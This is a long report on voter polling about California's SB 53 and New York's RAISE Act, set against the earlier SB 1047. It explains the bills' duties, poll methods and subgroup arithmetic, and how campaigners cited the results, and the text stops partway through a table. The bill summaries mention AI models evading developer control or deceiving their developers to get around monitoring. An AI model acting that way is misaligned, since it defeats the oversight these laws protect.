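# Voter polls on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and how they compare with the polls on SB 1047

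## What did SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and how did they differ from SB 1047?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) that December. Both require the largest AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They followed SB 1047, a broader California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

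Pollsters asked voters in the two states about rules of this kind before and after the veto. This report describes the bills first because a poll question has room for only a sentence or two, and a sentence that fits one bill can easily misdescribe another.

### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill barred release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

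SB 1047 would have required outside auditors to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026. The Attorney General could have sued over violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, seeking damages plus a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. Most short descriptions of the bill call this exposure to lawsuits "liability".

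Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of use, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to draft a policy framework. The group published its final report in June 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. In a statement accompanying the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), they described the report's approach as "trust but verify".

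Wiener had already introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to the bill-tracking site LegiScan (*CA SB53*, 2025). It became a transparency bill only in July, when his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced amendments based on the working group's recommendations. Any poll on SB 53 that spring would therefore have been about a different bill.

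### SB 53, duty by duty

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines two classes of company. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law applies only to large frontier developers.

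A large frontier developer must write a safety protocol, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it handles risks from models that it uses in-house. The statute sets the subjects but leaves the answers to the company, so a developer could satisfy it with lax thresholds as long as it followed them.

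The framework addresses only the foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover job losses, biased decisions or deepfakes.

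Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers must include basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

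Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

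Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. Except when a model deceives its developer, an incident counts only if someone has already been harmed, so the duty covers few near misses. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the public gets an annual summary with the names removed.

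SB 53 forbids a developer to silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. The term covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

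Under SB 53, large frontier developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. A smaller company that skips its transparency report breaks the law but doesn't risk this fine. The act also creates a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, by January 2027, but only if the legislature funds it.

SB 53 does not bar the release of a dangerous model, prescribe a test, require an outside audit or create a new claim for damages after a disaster. The Assembly committee called its approach "very light-touch". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) is more critical and attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to lobbying by the tech industry.

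SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors. Going by CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, these laws are separate from SB 53 and do not amend it.

### The RAISE Act before and after the governor's changes

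New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. The version passed in June (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) was much stricter than SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for their frontier models and exempted universities doing academic research.

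The June text of the RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. It also required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deployment. These limits on release resembled SB 1047's, so "transparency law" does not really describe the June text.

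The June text of the RAISE Act regulated testing less directly than SB 1047 did. It prescribed no particular test, but developers had to describe their testing procedures in detail in their published protocols and keep results that would let an outsider replicate the tests. The ban on risky releases also gave companies a strong reason to test.

The RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. Theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting without a user's request qualified even if no harm resulted, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could seek a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one. The act had no whistleblower section, although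 the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* listed one on the rights of employees when it was introduced.

Few New Yorkers would have learned about the release ban from the bill's publicity. When the Senate passed the bill, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) listed published protocols, disclosure of serious incidents and civil penalties, but not the ban.

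Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the RAISE Act "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she first proposed replacing the whole text with California's wording, and legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. She reportedly signed the June text on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would replace it in the new year.

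The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the agreed amendment, repeals and replaces the June article. It drops the ban on risky releases and the duty to put safeguards in place. The maximum penalties fall by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. The revenue threshold, the framework, the transparency reports and the four kinds of incident follow SB 53 almost word for word, so most near misses are no longer covered either.

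New York kept a few provisions that California lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one has occurred. The framework must describe the company's practices "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and large developers must register with it and fund it through fees. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), correctly presents these as gains over California but does not compare the signed law with the June text.

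Hochul signed the companion Senate bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after signature, which would have been 19 March 2026, about a week before Hochul signed the amendment. The state has since opened a registration portal, and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. In September Hochul said she would look for ways to build on the law, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported.

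The order of events matters more than the final text for interpreting the polls, because until the December deal, "the RAISE Act" meant the June version, which had a release ban and $30 million penalties.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as agreed, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for firms above $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | Same as SB 53 |
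| Publication | Safety protocol | Safety protocol; report on each new model | Safety protocol | Same as SB 53, "in detail" |
| Testing | Assessment before release; yearly outside audit | Company describes its own assessments | Company describes its tests in detail and keeps the results | Company describes its own assessments |
| Ban on risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, near misses included | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
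| Whistleblower rules | Yes, contractors included | Yes, for staff who handle incident risk | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Public computing plan | CalCompute | CalCompute, if funded | None | None |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | Replaced March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

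### Some survey basics

Polls on state bills survey adults, registered voters, or likely voters. Adults include non-citizens and people who never vote. Likely voters are those the pollster expects to turn out, based on their voting record or what they tell the pollster, and they tend to be older and more engaged in politics than adults overall. Polls of different populations can therefore differ by a few points even if nobody has changed their mind.

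Many pollsters now find respondents through online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, often for a small reward. The pollster then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, race, education and party. Weighting cannot correct for traits the pollster did not measure. This is a problem for polls about AI, because people who take online surveys for a reward may feel differently about technology from people who don't.

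The margin of error covers only chance differences between a random sample and the population. If a share *p* of *n* respondents gives a particular answer, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 respondents and an even split, that is about 3 points either way. This margin applies to the topline, the result for the whole sample. A crosstab, the result for a subgroup such as Republicans, has a larger margin because it includes fewer people. With 250 people, the margin is about 6 points.

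Comparisons are even less certain. In a poll with 400 Democrats and 250 Republicans, the party gap (Democratic support minus Republican support) has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. A change in that gap between two such polls has a margin of roughly 11 points. The real uncertainty is usually larger because panel samples are not random draws and weighting adds noise.

Groups that want a bill to pass or fail pay for many of the polls about it. These sponsors usually have a say in the wording and in whether the results are published. The results may accurately report how people answered the question, so the question needs to be read in full. It helps to know whether it was balanced, giving arguments on both sides before asking for an opinion, and whether it was a forced choice with no "not sure" option, which pushes undecided people to pick a side.

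How a poll question describes these bills matters a lot. A question about making companies test their models before release describes SB 1047 well, the June RAISE Act loosely and SB 53 hardly at all. "Report safety incidents" fits both enacted laws, as long as respondents don't assume the reports will be public.

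## What did New York voters say about the RAISE Act in 2025?

Only one published poll seems to have asked New Yorkers about the RAISE Act by name. The polling firm Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025, a few weeks before the legislature passed the bill. It found 84% in favour and 8% opposed. About 8% took neither side, so the question did not force a choice.

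Shelter (2025), in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul's Approval Surges*, announced the results on 9 June on Empire Report, a New York politics site. Matthew Shelter heads Beacon Research, and his article breaks down the support, though not the opposition, for nine groups of voters:

| Group | Support for the RAISE Act |
|---|---|
| All registered voters | 84% |
| Democrats | 87% |
| Republicans | 82% |
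| Unaffiliated voters | 71% |
| New York City | 87% |
| Suburbs | 82% |
| Upstate | 83% |
| White voters | 90% |
| Black voters | 97% |
| Hispanic voters | 79% |

Shelter gives a "credibility interval" of 3.5 points either way, slightly wider than the 3.1 points that the standard formula gives for 1,002 people. Pollsters use that term for online samples that are not drawn at random, where the range depends on a statistical model's assumptions.

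Answers to two other questions suggest that much of the support was mild. Sixty per cent thought the act would make families safer, 9% thought it would not, and almost a third gave neither answer. So at least 24% of the sample supported the act without saying that it would make families safer. Beacon also asked whether a candidate's support for the act would affect people's votes, and 64% said it would make them more likely to vote for the candidate, while 4% said less likely. Answers to such questions predict behaviour poorly, because people who like a proposal tend to use them to repeat their support.

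### Who paid, and what did voters hear?

Empire Report labelled the article "sponsored content", which means somebody paid to place it. Shelter names no client for the poll or the article, and the sponsor does not appear to be public. Beacon may have paid for both itself. The article was clearly meant for politicians, though. It came out as the legislative session was ending, told legislators that voters would reward them for backing the bill, and reported that Governor Hochul's approval rating had "jumped" to 54%, with 41% disapproving.

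Shelter's biography under the article lists long-standing work for the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee and for the unions SEIU and AFSCME. Beacon is an established firm and the Democratic half of the two-firm team that runs Fox News's national polls, so any bias is more likely to be in which results are made public than in the numbers themselves.

The questionnaire and full crosstabs don't appear to be public either. Professional standards call for pollsters to publish the sponsor and exact question wording with their results. Without the questionnaire, nobody outside the firm can check whether respondents heard any argument against the bill, or whether a question about AI dangers came just before the one about the bill. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, an industry campaign page, for example, warned that the act's paperwork could drive AI talent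 out of the state, and that startups would eventually cross the $100 million threshold because their training costs add up over the life of the company.

Shelter's account of the bill is the best clue to the wording. He writes that it would require companies building the most advanced AI systems to test them for catastrophic risks, such as disruption of the power grid and automated crime, before releasing them. If the tests found serious threats, companies would have to put reasonable safeguards in place or answer to the Attorney General. He does not mention published safety protocols or incident reports.

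If respondents read something similar, then 84% measures support for testing, safeguards and enforcement together. It doesn't show how many of them would have backed a law that only required companies to publish their protocols and report incidents. Even if the question did mention those duties, it asked about the bill as a whole.

The bill's sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, described it quite differently in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, a City & State op-ed that was online while Beacon was interviewing. They wrote that the bill "holds companies to their own commitments", creates transparency about severe risks and protects whistleblowers. After the bill passed, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, summarised it in terms of safety protocols, annual reviews and incident disclosure.

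The text was also still changing. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists provisions that were in an earlier draft but not the final one: an outside audit, broad whistleblower protection, and clauses that made it harder for a company to hide behind its corporate structure. Voters interviewed in May could not have been judging the exact bill that passed in June, and certainly not the amended act, which dropped the duty to put safeguards in place, half of what Shelter described.

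### Do the subgroup figures add up?

A poll's total is the average of its subgroups, weighted by their size, so readers can roughly check the total against the subgroup figures even without crosstabs. If they do not fit together, the cause is how the pollster defined, weighted or reported the groups. Chance cannot explain the mismatch, because the total and the subgroups come from the same people's answers.

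The regional figures are consistent with the statewide result. New York City has about 40% of the state's voters, the suburbs about 25% and upstate about 35%, and weighting the regional figures by those shares gives an average of 84%.

The party figures fit only if the sample contained few unaffiliated voters. New York has roughly two registered Democrats for every Republican. With that ratio, average support among the two parties' voters is (2 × 87 + 82) / 3, or 85.3%. If *u* is the unaffiliated share of the sample, then:

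85.3 × (1 − *u*) + 71 × *u* = 84

This puts *u* at about 9% of the sample, or between 2% and 16% allowing for rounding in the published figures. But about a quarter of New York's registered voters belong to no party. Changing the ratio of Democrats to Republicans doesn't explain the gap, since *u* would be only 19% even with no Republicans in the sample. Members of minor parties, whom Shelter does not list, are too few to explain it either.

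A good innocent explanation is that Beacon may have asked people which party they felt closer to and counted those who leaned towards one as Democrats or Republicans. National surveys that do this usually find that around one person in ten leans neither way, which is close to 9%. The 71% would then describe people with little attachment to politics, who are more likely to answer "not sure", so it would not necessarily mean that they were more likely to oppose the act.

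Another possibility is that Beacon interviewed too few unaffiliated voters and did not correct for it. The Siena Research Institute, a university pollster that regularly surveys the state, weights its samples to match the Board of Elections' party registration figures (*Early Look at 2026*, 2025). Shelter does not say which variables Beacon used to weight its sample.

Either way, the total changes little. If half the sample were Democrats, a quarter Republicans and a quarter unaffiliated, the published party figures would average about 82%. The subgroup results are much less precise. Nine per cent of 1,002 is about 90 people, so the 71% has a margin of error of around 9 points. The gap between the parties is 5 points, and its margin of error is also about 5 points, assuming twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Beacon's data therefore can't rule out that the two parties' voters were equally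 supportive.

The figures by race are harder to explain. Support was 90% among white voters and 97% among Black voters, who together make up around three-quarters of the electorate, yet the total was 84%. Suppose the sample was 62% white, 13% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% everyone else, mostly Asian American voters. Support in that last group would have to be about 37% for the total to be 84%, and no other group in the table is below 71%. If the sample had contained only white, Black and Hispanic voters, more than half of it would have had to be Hispanic, in a state where Hispanic people are about a fifth of the population.

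Three things could have gone wrong without anyone meaning to mislead:

- Beacon may have left people with no opinion out of the race figures. On that basis the total would be 84 / (84 + 8), or 91%, and the three published figures average about 89% in the sample described above.
- Shelter may have quoted race figures from before weighting and a total from after it.
- One number may be a typing error. The white figure is the likeliest candidate, since it is higher than support in any of the three party groups and 7 points above support upstate, the whitest part of the state. If it were 83%, the sums would work without difficulty.

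The race figures are best left unused until Beacon publishes its crosstabs. If they are right and the total is wrong, overall support would be higher than 84%, so the mismatch is no reason to doubt that a large majority of these respondents approved of what they read. But it does make it unwise to rely on differences between groups, including the small gap between Democrats and Republicans.

The 84% support is also not exceptional, because New Yorkers of both parties regularly give this kind of support to proposals that put duties on companies. On the last day of Beacon's interviews, WAMC's *New Yorkers like some of Hochul's policies but aren't enthusiastic* (2025) reported a Siena poll in which 82% of voters backed a rule that subscriptions must be easy to cancel, including 86% of Democrats, 76% of Republicans and 79% of independents. Nine months later, Beacon found 86% support for Hochul's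 plan to change car insurance. PoliticsNY's *86% of voters back Hochul plan to cut car insurance rates* (2026), which announced the result, called the number "so lopsided it barely looks real", and the plan again had support in all the party groups.

Most people had probably never heard of the RAISE Act in May 2025, so they were judging a short description of it. When a description includes a danger and a sensible-sounding remedy but no drawbacks, most people will agree with it. Support for the RAISE Act was 2 points higher than support for easier cancellation, but the two polls used different methods, so a difference that small isn't meaningful.

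### What campaigners did with the 84%

Supporters of the bill cited the figure until Hochul made her decision in December. They cited it alongside several different descriptions of what the act did.

The clearest case is Care2's petition *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*. It starts with a description of the bill that matches Shelter's almost word for word, down to the power grid and automated crime, and says that 84% of New Yorkers "support the bill's goals". The letter below, which people are asked to sign, says that the bill "simply requires" the largest developers to publish and follow basic safety protocols and report major incidents, and then cites the same 84%. A reader would naturally conclude that 84% of New Yorkers had endorsed a law with just those requirements.

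Another version of the Care2 letter, with the subject line "Don't Water Down the RAISE Act", asks Hochul to keep the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass death or billions of dollars in damage. It also cites the 84% to support this ban, the strictest clause in the bill, which Shelter's account doesn't mention either.

Each letter describes something that was in the June text, but Beacon apparently asked about testing and safeguards, so its figure can't be used as evidence of support for whichever clause a campaigner wants to defend. The petition's phrase "support the bill's goals" is a little more careful than "support the RAISE Act" in Shelter's article, but it makes the figure even easier to misapply, because hardly anyone objects to the goal of preventing catastrophes.

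The Care2 petition closely matches Shelter's article. The petition mentions the bill's passage, so it came later than the article and may just repeat its wording. Or both may have drawn on the same campaign material, in which case the wording that Shelter used, and perhaps the wording that voters saw, came from the bill's supporters. No public source shows which happened.

The LessWrong post drew a similar unsupported conclusion in good faith. It summarized the bill in one sentence, as a duty on the top AI companies to set out their safety practices and to tell the authorities if a model misbehaved. It then cited Beacon's 84% as a sign that "the populace at large seems to support RAISE". The post mainly aimed to persuade New Yorkers to ask Hochul for a law stronger than SB 53, so it was using the poll to argue for provisions that the published results don't cover.

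Some supporters of the bill didn't cite a poll. *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025), a November op-ed by the bill's Assembly sponsor and the president of the Public Employees Federation, described the bill as clear safety protocols and quick reporting of problems. A letter to Hochul from New York parents, which the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project (2025) posted in December, didn't cite a poll either.

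The parents' letter does show how unclear the bill's public image had become by then. Within a page, it says that the act would make companies test for extreme risks and would stop them from releasing a system with a catastrophic flaw until they had fixed it. It also says that the act "relies on transparency rather than prescriptive mandates", although a ban on release is a prescriptive mandate. If committed supporters could describe the act in both ways in one letter, a pollster with only two sentences to describe it was bound to leave out a lot.

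### Other polls in New York

No rival poll on the act seems to have been published, which is a little surprising given how much the industry spent opposing it. Opponents may have thought their own poll would get no better result, or they may have run private polls and not released them. Since either is possible, the lack of a rival poll is weak evidence about public opinion.

The closest thing to an industry-funded poll predates the RAISE Act. *Two Out of Three New Yorkers Support Empire AI Project* (2024), from Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's tech companies, reported a survey of 1,008 voters on a state plan for an AI computing centre in Buffalo. It found 67% in favour and 16% opposed. Respondents were judging a public investment, so the result has no bearing on their views on safety rules. It does show that many New Yorkers were open to AI development, and some who liked the computing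 centre would presumably have liked the RAISE Act as well.

Siena and Marist, the university pollsters best placed to measure opinion neutrally, do not appear to have published a question on the act in 2025. Their methods would have been a useful check on Beacon's online-only sample. Marist Poll (2025), for example, surveyed 1,204 New York adults that April by live phone call, by text message and online.

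Siena ran a survey about AI in spring 2026, after Hochul had signed the act. According to Siena Research Institute's *NY Split on Pros and Cons of AI* (2026), 43% of state residents thought the disadvantages of AI were too great, 37% thought the advantages outweighed them, and 19% did not know. The release also covers chatbot use, trust in chatbots' answers and how often people see AI-generated content. Neither it nor the Glens Falls Business Journal's *Siena Poll Shows Two-Thirds Of New Yorkers Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports anything on regulation.

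The Siena data are still useful for judging Beacon's method. Siena Research Institute (2026) found that 95% of New Yorkers under 35 were familiar with AI chatbots, against 38% of those aged 65 and over. Familiarity barely differed by party, at 71% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 68% of everyone else. A poll conducted only online misses people who seldom use the internet. These people are mostly older, and older people know least about AI. Beacon's total doesn't show whether they would have been warier of the technology and so keener on the act, or more inclined to answer "not sure".

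The other survey that included New York voters was *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, conducted in February 2026, after the RAISE Act had been signed. The AI Policy Institute, which commissions polls and argues for AI regulation, surveyed likely voters in ten competitive congressional districts, including New York's 17th, north of New York City. The headline results pool these voters with others from Iowa to Arizona, so they don't show what New Yorkers in particular thought.

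## What did Californians say in 2025 while SB 53 was being debated?

No published poll in 2025 appears to have asked Californians about SB 53, either by name or by describing it. Three statewide surveys between April and August asked about AI rules more generally. Large majorities wanted the government to make AI companies act safely, but the question closest to SB 53 included mandatory testing, which the bill did not require.

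### The missing poll on SB 53

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 53. Economic Security Project Action, the national organisation behind Economic Security California Action, had paid for a poll on SB 1047. Its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) came out eleven days before Newsom's veto. It is a little odd, then, that no similar poll seems to exist for SB 53.

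The co-sponsors had less time to run a poll than they had with SB 1047, and probably less need for one. SB 53 became a transparency bill only in July 2025 and reached the governor in September. By then, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, could present the bill as carrying out the recommendations of experts Newsom had convened, so he probably needed less persuading than he had before he vetoed SB 1047. Somebody may also have run a poll and kept the results private.

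The closest thing to a poll on SB 53 came in May 2026, after the law took effect. Public Policy Polling surveyed 866 likely voters in California's 23rd congressional district, which Republican Jay Obernolte represents. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte's Constituents Oppose Congressman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported that 56% opposed his efforts to weaken California's AI laws on catastrophic risk, and that 43% would be less likely to vote for a candidate who supported weakening them. SB 53 is the obvious example of such a law, but the press release doesn't name it.

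The 56% is somewhat notable because the district elected a Republican. But the advocacy group that paid for the poll was campaigning against Obernolte, and few people will support "weakening" a safety law. The other results in the release were similar: 58% opposed weakening the state's chatbot laws, and 60% opposed speeding up permits for data centres by bypassing local communities. Voters may have been reacting to the congressman, or to tech companies in general, more than to catastrophic risk.

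### Testing and safety plans

The 2025 question closest to SB 53 came from Carnegie California, the West Coast programme of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. YouGov interviewed 1,601 adults in English and Spanish between 27 June and 24 July. In *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), 77% agreed (57% strongly and 20% somewhat) that the government should make AI companies run safety tests on their most advanced systems and set out in detail how they will prevent harm.

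The second half of that statement fairly describes the safety protocols in SB 53, but the first half doesn't, because the law lets each company decide which tests to run. The 77% who agreed therefore doesn't show how many people would support a law that requires only plans. People often agree with a pair of proposals because they like one of them, and some respondents may have thought a plan was worth little without tests.

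The Carnegie team did ask about disclosure on its own, but the question concerned personal information rather than safety protocols. Eighty-three per cent of respondents agreed that companies should have to tell people which personal information an automated system uses to make important decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan or a job. Respondents could see how that rule would benefit them. A published safety protocol benefits the public much less directly, because few people will ever read one and the benefit depends on journalists, researchers and regulators noticing when a company falls short.

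Respondents also heard no argument against testing and plans before saying how far they agreed with the statement they read. In the same part of the survey, 72% agreed that organisations investing in AI tools should help establish guidelines for their safe use, 5 points below the figure for government requirements. Many people evidently agreed with both, although opponents of regulation often propose industry guidelines as the alternative to it.

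Costs can change how voters answer a poll. A Politico poll that summer, described below, found that California voters supported tax incentives for electric cars but were wary of rules to phase out sales of petrol cars (Nieves, 2025, *California voters support EV tax incentives, but are wary of sales mandates*). Californians seem to be more careful when a rule would affect what they can buy. Carnegie's statement about testing didn't mention any costs.

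The survey covered adults, including people who aren't registered to vote, so support among voters was probably higher than 77%. On a separate question about whistleblowers, support was 83% among registered voters, 60% among everyone else and 79% overall. If the same pattern held for testing and plans, support among registered voters would be about 81%.

The statement referred to "the government" without specifying state or federal, so a respondent who wanted Congress to set a single national rule could have agreed with it and still opposed a California law. That was a common position among critics of state AI bills in 2025. Klaus and colleagues also give no party figures for this question, so their results don't show whether Republicans were less supportive than Democrats.

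Carnegie published the results on 9 October, ten days after Newsom signed SB 53, so they were not public during the debate over the bill. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work. The researchers took suggestions from outside advisers in government, industry and civil society, but say they alone decided the questions.

### Whistleblowers and public computing

The Carnegie survey gives clearer evidence on whistleblower protection than on any other part of SB 53. Seventy-nine per cent supported a state policy to protect people at technology companies who speak out about their employers' illegal use of AI, and 8% opposed it. SB 53 protects a much smaller group of employees, but it also lets them report serious dangers that break no law. Most supporters of the policy in the survey would presumably accept SB 53's version, though some might find it inadequate.

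Support was nearly the same in both parties, at 86% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans. The strength of that support differed more. Klaus and colleagues give party figures for several questions about safety and protection, and the same pattern appears in most of them:

| Statement or policy | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect tech whistleblowers: support | 86% | 84% | 2 points |
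| Protect tech whistleblowers: strongly support | 71% | 56% | 15 points |
| Making AI safe needs a nationwide effort: agree | 76% | 68% | 8 points |
| Making AI safe needs a nationwide effort: strongly agree | 51% | 36% | 15 points |
| Put safety ahead of innovation: strongly agree | 60% | 46% | 14 points |
| Protect workers from displacement by AI: support | 79% | 58% | 21 points |
| Protect workers from displacement by AI: strongly support | 60% | 35% | 25 points |

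The paper doesn't say whether its party figures on safety and innovation include people who only somewhat agreed. The figures are consistent with the 53% of all respondents who strongly agreed, so the table lists them as strong agreement.

The researchers report a margin of error of 3.4 points for the whole sample, while the standard formula gives 2.4 points for 1,601 people. The difference presumably reflects weighting, and it makes the survey about as precise as a random sample of 830 people. If the sample had roughly the same party mix as California's voter rolls, the margin of error is around 7 points for the 2-point gap on whistleblowers and around 9 points for the 15-point gap in strong support. So the two parties may have been equally likely to support whistleblowers, but Democrats very probably felt more strongly about it.

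That difference matters when a bill faces a campaign against it, because people who support a policy only somewhat are generally easier to talk out of it. A survey without opposing arguments may therefore understate the party gap that a real debate would produce. Responses to the worker-protection question also suggest this. Republican support was 26 points lower for worker protection than for whistleblower protection, which is a less expensive kind of intervention.

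CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, was less popular than any rule on companies. Only 45% supported it, although the question described its goal as making AI "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable for all". A majority of Democrats (56%) supported it, while more Republicans opposed it (42%) than supported it. It was the only provision of SB 53 that Carnegie asked about almost as it appears in the bill, and the only one on which the parties took opposite sides. The result shows that respondents didn't simply approve of every proposal.

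Subtracting the CalCompute result from the whistleblower result would not give a reliable estimate of support for SB 53. Voters who dislike one part of a bill often support the whole, and a pollster with two sentences to describe SB 53 might well have left CalCompute out.

The Carnegie paper's age figures on whether AI safety needs a nationwide effort must be wrong. The paper reports strong agreement from 97% of people aged 45 and over and 69% of younger people, but only 67% of the whole sample agreed either strongly or somewhat. Each age figure is probably the sum of the percentages for two age brackets. The party figures are unaffected and are consistent with the total.

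### Laws or company promises

TechEquity's *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025) came out in August, while SB 53 was before the legislature. TechEquity, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter rules on the tech industry, commissioned the survey, which asked Californians to choose between binding laws and trusting companies. The research firm Diffusion ran the project, called the AI Compass, with the Democratic polling firm Lake Research Partners and the consultancy Voss Strategy. They surveyed 1,400 adults online between 29 April and 8 May and held focus groups with 21 people on 10 July.

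Seventy per cent chose strong laws, and 18% thought that companies should be trusted to innovate responsibly without government interference. This is better evidence than Carnegie's 77% in one respect, because respondents were offered an alternative to regulation. But that alternative was extreme, and neither option clearly matched the views of the many opponents of SB 53 who wanted federal rules or industry standards.

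Accounts of the poll also differ on what the 70% supported. Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, the longer report on the project, says they supported strong laws to force companies to make AI "safe and secure". TechEquity says in one place that they supported strong laws to make AI "fair", and in another that they supported safeguards against "the most common harms". A law against biased hiring software would fit the second description and perhaps the third, while SB 53 would fit only the first, and only for people who consider it a strong law.

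Whether SB 53 is a strong law is debatable. It is binding and carries penalties, but it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. One focus-group participant complained that a company will keep breaking the law if it earns more than the fine costs. SB 53's fines apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue. One participant's opinion is little evidence of what Californians think, but it shows why someone who favors "strong laws" may not favor SB 53.

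The researchers sorted respondents into five groups according to their attitudes, and more people in every group preferred laws to trust in companies:

| Group | Share of sample | Strong laws | Trust companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | 48% | 37% |
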